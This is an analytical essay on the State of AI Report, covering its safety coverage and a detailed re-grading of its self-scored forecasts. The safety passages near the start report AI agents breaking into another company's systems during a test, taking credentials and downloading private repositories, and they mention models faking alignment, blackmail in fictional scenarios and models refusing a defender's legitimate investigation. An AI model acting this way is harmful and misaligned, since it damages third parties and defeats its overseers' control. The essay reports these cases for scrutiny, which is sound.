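On safety, the 2025 edition paid more attention to what researchers could measure. Benaich summarises the safety section as a turn "toward behavior we can test", including whether models hide unwanted actions and whether people can monitor their reasoning. The reviewers included Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, and Xander Davies, who works on safeguards at the UK's AI Security Institute. Neither had reviewed the 2024 edition. Reviewing the report doesn't mean they endorsed its framing.

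The launch essay still had some of the older tone. Air Street Press reported that models could pretend to be aligned and could exploit flaws in code faster than people could fix them. It then wrote, "But users love AI anyway", and moved on to its survey, although AI's popularity doesn't address either problem.

The safety part of the 2026 launch page is much more serious. It leads with the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Benaich reports that they ran code on 41 of the company's production machines, accessed credentials and downloaded four private repositories. The research groups METR and Redwood found that about 700 agents had joined the attack after receiving tasks that were accidentally impossible, and that some had recognised they were acting unethically.

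This incident is strong evidence against the 2024 view that agents were too brittle to be dangerous. The test was unusual because OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards, but the agents damaged another company's real systems. The incident doesn't show that AI threatens human survival, and Benaich doesn't claim that it does. He draws more practical lessons, such as the need to give defenders equally capable tools. Commercial models had refused to help Hugging Face investigate because its requests contained attack code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model.

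Benaich also covers deliberate misuse and progress on safety. A group in northern Yemen used Anthropic's Claude to develop guidance software for weapons and test-fired a rocket, although the test apparently failed. Anthropic cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in fictional scenarios by training a model on documents explaining its values, but Benaich cautions that the gain may not carry over to real use. These passages include the conditions of each result, unlike the 2024 slogans.

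He then turns to the labs' debate about slowing down. OpenAI paused some training work after the incident, Anthropic paused selected research, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Benaich asks who should be able to require a pause and how anyone would verify it. Safety advocates have raised questions like these since at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause.

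The launch page leaves out evidence that at least one lab had weakened its promises. In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and found it unclear who at the company could stop a release without executives' agreement. The institute is an advocate, so its judgements need to be read with some care, but this finding bears on Benaich's question about who can require a pause. He also doesn't return to the "vibe-shift" of 2024, although some of the companies he had described as moving on from safety were now asking for ways to slow their own industry.

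## Forecasts graded by their own authors

Each edition of the State of AI Report ends with six to ten forecasts for the next twelve months, and the following edition includes a verdict on them. In the 2021 deck, Benaich and Hogarth wrote that they included this yearly review "to keep us honest". On his page for language models, Benaich lists the public scorecard under "Accountability" among the features that set the report apart.

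The authors are accountable in that anyone can look up what they forecast and how they judged it. They could still be wrong most of the time or grade themselves too generously. Independent grading would require someone with no interest in the score to decide which forecasts came true. The authors don't claim independence, and they answer the question of who grades the forecasts with "The report's authors, in public."

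### The rules and the record

On its accuracy page, the State of AI Report team promises forecasts that readers can check within about a year, because each names an event, a threshold or a deadline. The team grades a forecast as partial if it was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", for example by predicting the right event but the wrong size, and it gives a one-line reason for every verdict. It also promises never to edit a forecast's wording after publication or quietly revise a verdict. It admits that grading takes judgement and advises readers to treat partials with suspicion.

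State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, and 57% if each partial counts as half a hit.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Strict hit rate | Half-credit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
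| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |

The 2025 forecasts did worst on the strict measure, but the drop looks much smaller with half credit, which the only percentage column in the accuracy page's yearly table uses. The authors don't always use half credit in their publicity. In the 2025 launch essay, Air Street Press gave the score for the previous year's forecasts as "5/10", not the 60% they get with half credit.

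### How hard the forecasts were

Comparing the strict hit rate of 48% to coin tossing means little unless we know how likely the predicted events were. Five hits out of ten would be remarkable if each event had a 10% chance of happening, but poor if each had an 80% chance. Many forecasters deal with this by giving probabilities, so that others can check whether the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The State of AI Report doesn't publish probabilities or base rates (how often events of each kind normally happen).

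They reply that most of their forecasts concern unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing or a dollar threshold being crossed within a year. They write that a forecast of nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing".

The full list mostly supports them. At least four forecasts did predict that little would change: that deep learning would stay dominant, that self-driving cars would remain largely experimental, that global AI rules would stay mostly voluntary, and that Nvidia's challengers would fail to weaken its position. Three of these were hits and one was a partial. The self-driving forecast was very safe, since it allowed each company up to 15 million miles in a year and the authors' figure for Waymo was 1.45 million. But the strict hit rate is still 46% if all four are excluded, so easy forecasts of this kind explain little of the record.

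Vague wording is harder to allow for. Six forecasts from the 2018 to 2021 editions depended on a company or laboratory making a "breakthrough", and the authors decided what counted as one. They graded four as hits, one as partial and one as a miss. Almost anyone would accept some of these achievements, such as DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2, but others are more debatable. The authors counted the forecast of a significant breakthrough in China as a hit partly because a Chinese team had trained an image-recognition model in four minutes.

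Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site, comes closest to giving an outside probability for the predictions. Thirty-one people took part between 10 November and 31 December 2020. Their median forecast was about four out of eight, and the report's authors later awarded five hits. The participants therefore gave the average prediction about an even chance, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that most of these events were unlikely. But they had later information than the authors, including DeepMind's announcement of AlphaFold 2 on 30 November. They were also predicting the authors' grades, so anyone who expected lenient grading would have chosen a higher number.

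Thirty people took part in the follow-up, Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2021 predictions will be judged true* (2021), and the report's authors later judged four of the eight predictions true. Both questions measure how well outsiders could anticipate the grades, not whether the grades were right.

The Batch criticized the forecasts as too easy. *The Year AI Went Industrial* called the 2025 set mostly "matters of course" and paraphrased three examples: AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, an AI-produced film would draw a large audience, and opposition to data centres would sway state elections.

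The authors graded none of the three forecasts a hit. They graded the retail forecast a miss because they found no retailer that had reached 5% and no evidence for its second condition, $5 billion of spending on advertising by AI agents. They graded the film forecast a partial. An AI short called *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote, and the cinema chain AMC declined to screen it after a backlash, but the authors couldn't establish broad acclaim. The forecast about opposition to data centres was also graded a partial. The opposition became a campaign issue and critics won primaries, but the report came out in October, before the November elections.

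The Batch was right that the trends were easy to see coming, but the forecasts were harder because they set conditions, and each condition lowers the odds. Two independent conditions with a 50% chance each have a 25% chance of both being met. Three examples can't establish how hard the other seven forecasts were, but two hits in ten doesn't suggest that the set was easy.

The Neuron's *8 AI predictions for 2025* praised the 2024 edition for being transparent about which past forecasts had been right or wrong, then gave quick reactions to eight new ones in advance of their outcomes. The newsletter's writers were right in thinking that Nvidia's challengers would probably fail and in disagreeing that interest in humanoid robots would cool.

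### Re-grading five of the hits

The authors warn about partials, but some of the most doubtful verdicts are hits. The scorecard prints its reasons, so an outsider can compare them with the forecasts. At least five of the 33 hits fail a condition stated in the forecast itself.

The oldest example is a 2018 forecast that a major research institution would "go dark", withholding key work because of geopolitical concerns. As evidence, the State of AI Report cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit that made its research "non-disclosed by default", and OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Both organisations did withhold work, but the forecast was wrong about the motive. MIRI was mainly worried about speeding up dangerous AI, and OpenAI about people using GPT-2 for spam and fake news.

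The 2020 State of AI Report predicted the first language model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. As evidence that this had come true, Benaich and Hogarth cited a demonstration that Microsoft's software could train models with up to 32 trillion. A demonstration of training capacity is progress, but it isn't a finished model that anyone can use. In the 2021 deck, they added that it was unclear whether such models could learn better representations than existing ones, but the scorecard omits this caveat.

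The clearest case is a 2021 forecast, because it can be checked with arithmetic. It was that a small hybrid model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters. The record holder had 2.44 billion parameters and scored 90.88%. Google's MaxViT had 475 million, about a fifth as many, and scored 89.53%. It missed both conditions, and the authors themselves wrote that it "almost matched" the record.

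Whether the 2022 forecast that "dedicated AI Alignment organisations" would receive more than $100 million came true depends on whether Anthropic counts as one. The scorecard cites the up to $4 billion that the company raised in September 2023, while State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* cites a different round, $450 million in May. Both are far above the threshold, and spending 23% of the smaller round on alignment would be enough to exceed $100 million. But the forecast was about dedicated organisations, and counting Anthropic as one repeats a generous assumption from the report's 2022 chart of safety funding.

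The scorecard lists the last of the five, from 2023, as a prediction that a large AI company "acquires or builds" a company making chips for running AI models. The 2024 deck "broadened" the forecast to this wording. The authors disclosed the change in a bracketed note, but it contradicts the promise that the original wording is never edited. Their evidence was that Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and that large cloud companies were building their own chips. Neither is the acquisition of a chip company, so even a partial grade could be generous.

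Turning these five hits into partials gives 28 hits, 18 partials and 23 misses. The strict hit rate falls from 48% to 41% and the half-credit rate from 57% to 54%. The 2020 total drops to four hits, which matches the median Metaculus forecast. Scores fall most for safety, because its only two hits from the 2018 to 2024 editions, the "goes dark" and alignment-funding forecasts, both become partials. This cuts its half-credit rate from 67% to 33%, although three forecasts are too few for either figure to mean much.

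### Misses and harsh verdicts

The authors probably also graded one of their forecasts too harshly. In 2023, they forecast that financial institutions would launch debt funds for AI chips (GPUs) to replace venture capital. They recorded a miss and wrote that there was "no debt route yet". In May 2024, five months before that verdict, the cloud company CoreWeave had announced $7.5 billion in debt financing led by Blackstone and Magnetar to expand its GPU business. The authors' stated reason was therefore wrong, and the forecast probably deserves a partial. It doesn't deserve a full hit, because a loan to one company isn't a debt fund.

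The authors also graded themselves harshly on a 2022 forecast that Nvidia would announce a strategic relationship with an organisation focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Nvidia invested in several, including Cohere, Inflection and Adept, but the authors counted the forecast as only partly correct because Nvidia hadn't chosen just one. The forecast's wording would normally cover a company that formed several such relationships.

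The authors graded their Apple prediction a miss, which conflicts with their own rules. They had predicted in 2024 that Apple's research would speed up personal AI that runs on people's devices. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* explains that the trend arrived, but other companies' small open models drove it, while Apple agreed to pay Google roughly $1 billion a year for a model to power Siri. The authors had mistaken good research for an ability to ship good products. They describe the error as the right trend with the wrong protagonist, and their definition of a partial includes "the right trend through the wrong actor".

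Correcting these three verdicts and the five hits gives a strict hit rate of 42% and a half-credit rate of 56%. A tougher grader could also downgrade three more verdicts by one step each, which would lower the rates to 39% and 54%. The State of AI Report gave itself a hit for predicting AI agents that surpass humans in rich games because two systems had made "progress in this direction". It claimed another for predicting that an AI-generated song would reach the top of the American or Spotify charts, based on an earlier song and one that reached number 27 in Germany. It also gave itself a partial for predicting an election investigation that had not happened, commenting, "Not yet, but there's still time."

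The strict hit rate therefore depends a good deal on who does the grading, while the half-credit rate stays within a few points of the published rate. *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard*, a review of another set of AI forecasts, also warns that grading by verdict "compresses real uncertainty" and that reasonable people can draw the lines between verdicts differently.

The authors have graded more strictly over time, which makes the yearly scores hard to compare. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), an article on a Korean commentary site, reported that they graded 2025 forecasts with several conditions on all of those conditions, not just the easiest. The ImageNet forecast would not have passed under that standard. The low score for 2025 may therefore reflect stricter grading as well as worse forecasting.

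The State of AI Report mostly attributes its missed forecasts to timing. In 2018, it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. It graded that forecast a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report doesn't claim credit for being early, on the grounds that a forecast should count as wrong if it hasn't come true by its deadline.

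Their other main post-mortem is about investment in humanoid robots, which they expected in 2024 to decline as companies struggled to find paying uses for them. It roughly doubled to $3 billion in 2025, and one company, Figure, raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion. State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Humanoids* argues that the doubts about deployment could still prove right, but that investors were willing to pay for the chance that robots would become a major platform. The forecast had treated commercial success and continued funding as one question. This is a useful lesson, and the forecast was too pessimistic about the industry, which is not the error one would expect from an investor promoting it.

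Investment was also one of their two weakest topics in a July 2026 analysis, with a half-credit rate of 38%, compared with 63% for research. This is a little surprising for a venture capitalist, but the investment rate is based on only four forecasts and would have matched the research rate if one miss had been a hit.

The authors choose more flattering examples when they promote the report. In the 2026 launch essay, Benaich named three past calls, all hits. *The Calls We Got Right* begins with the data-centre forecast, which they graded only partially correct, but it explains the grade and gives the overall hit rate.

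### A forecast without a definition

The last of the 2026 edition's nine new forecasts is "AGI 2027," with no definition of AGI. Lee argues that nobody can grade it, because in a year some people will believe AGI has arrived, others will believe it is far off, and neither side will be able to prove the other wrong.

He contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. LEAP defines AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The experts' median date was 2050, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. The 2027 date could still be right, since Benaich may have something much less demanding in mind, but readers can't tell whether he does.

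Lee considers the defences that "AGI 2027" may be more of a declaration to mark the report's coming tenth anniversary than a serious measurement, and that leaving out the definition could be honest when experts disagree about what AGI is. These defences are weaker because the forecast is on a scorecard that promises checkable claims. The authors had similar trouble in 2019, when they gave a grade of partial to the forecast that deep learning would continue to dominate and admitted that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

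The other eight forecasts are better. Lee expects four to be easy to grade from public records, including whether Visa or Mastercard introduces a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. He rates two as moderately difficult, because a company might not disclose that someone had stolen its model or that an agent had copied itself. Two more, including whether an autonomous AI team has beaten human-led research, are hard because they need an agreed measure of success.

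Lee considered the failed forecast about shopping agents the most useful of the 2025 forecasts. Its 5% threshold let readers learn that agents were buying things, but not yet on the scale the authors expected. Benaich could make "AGI 2027" similarly useful by publishing a test for it well before he grades it in October 2027.
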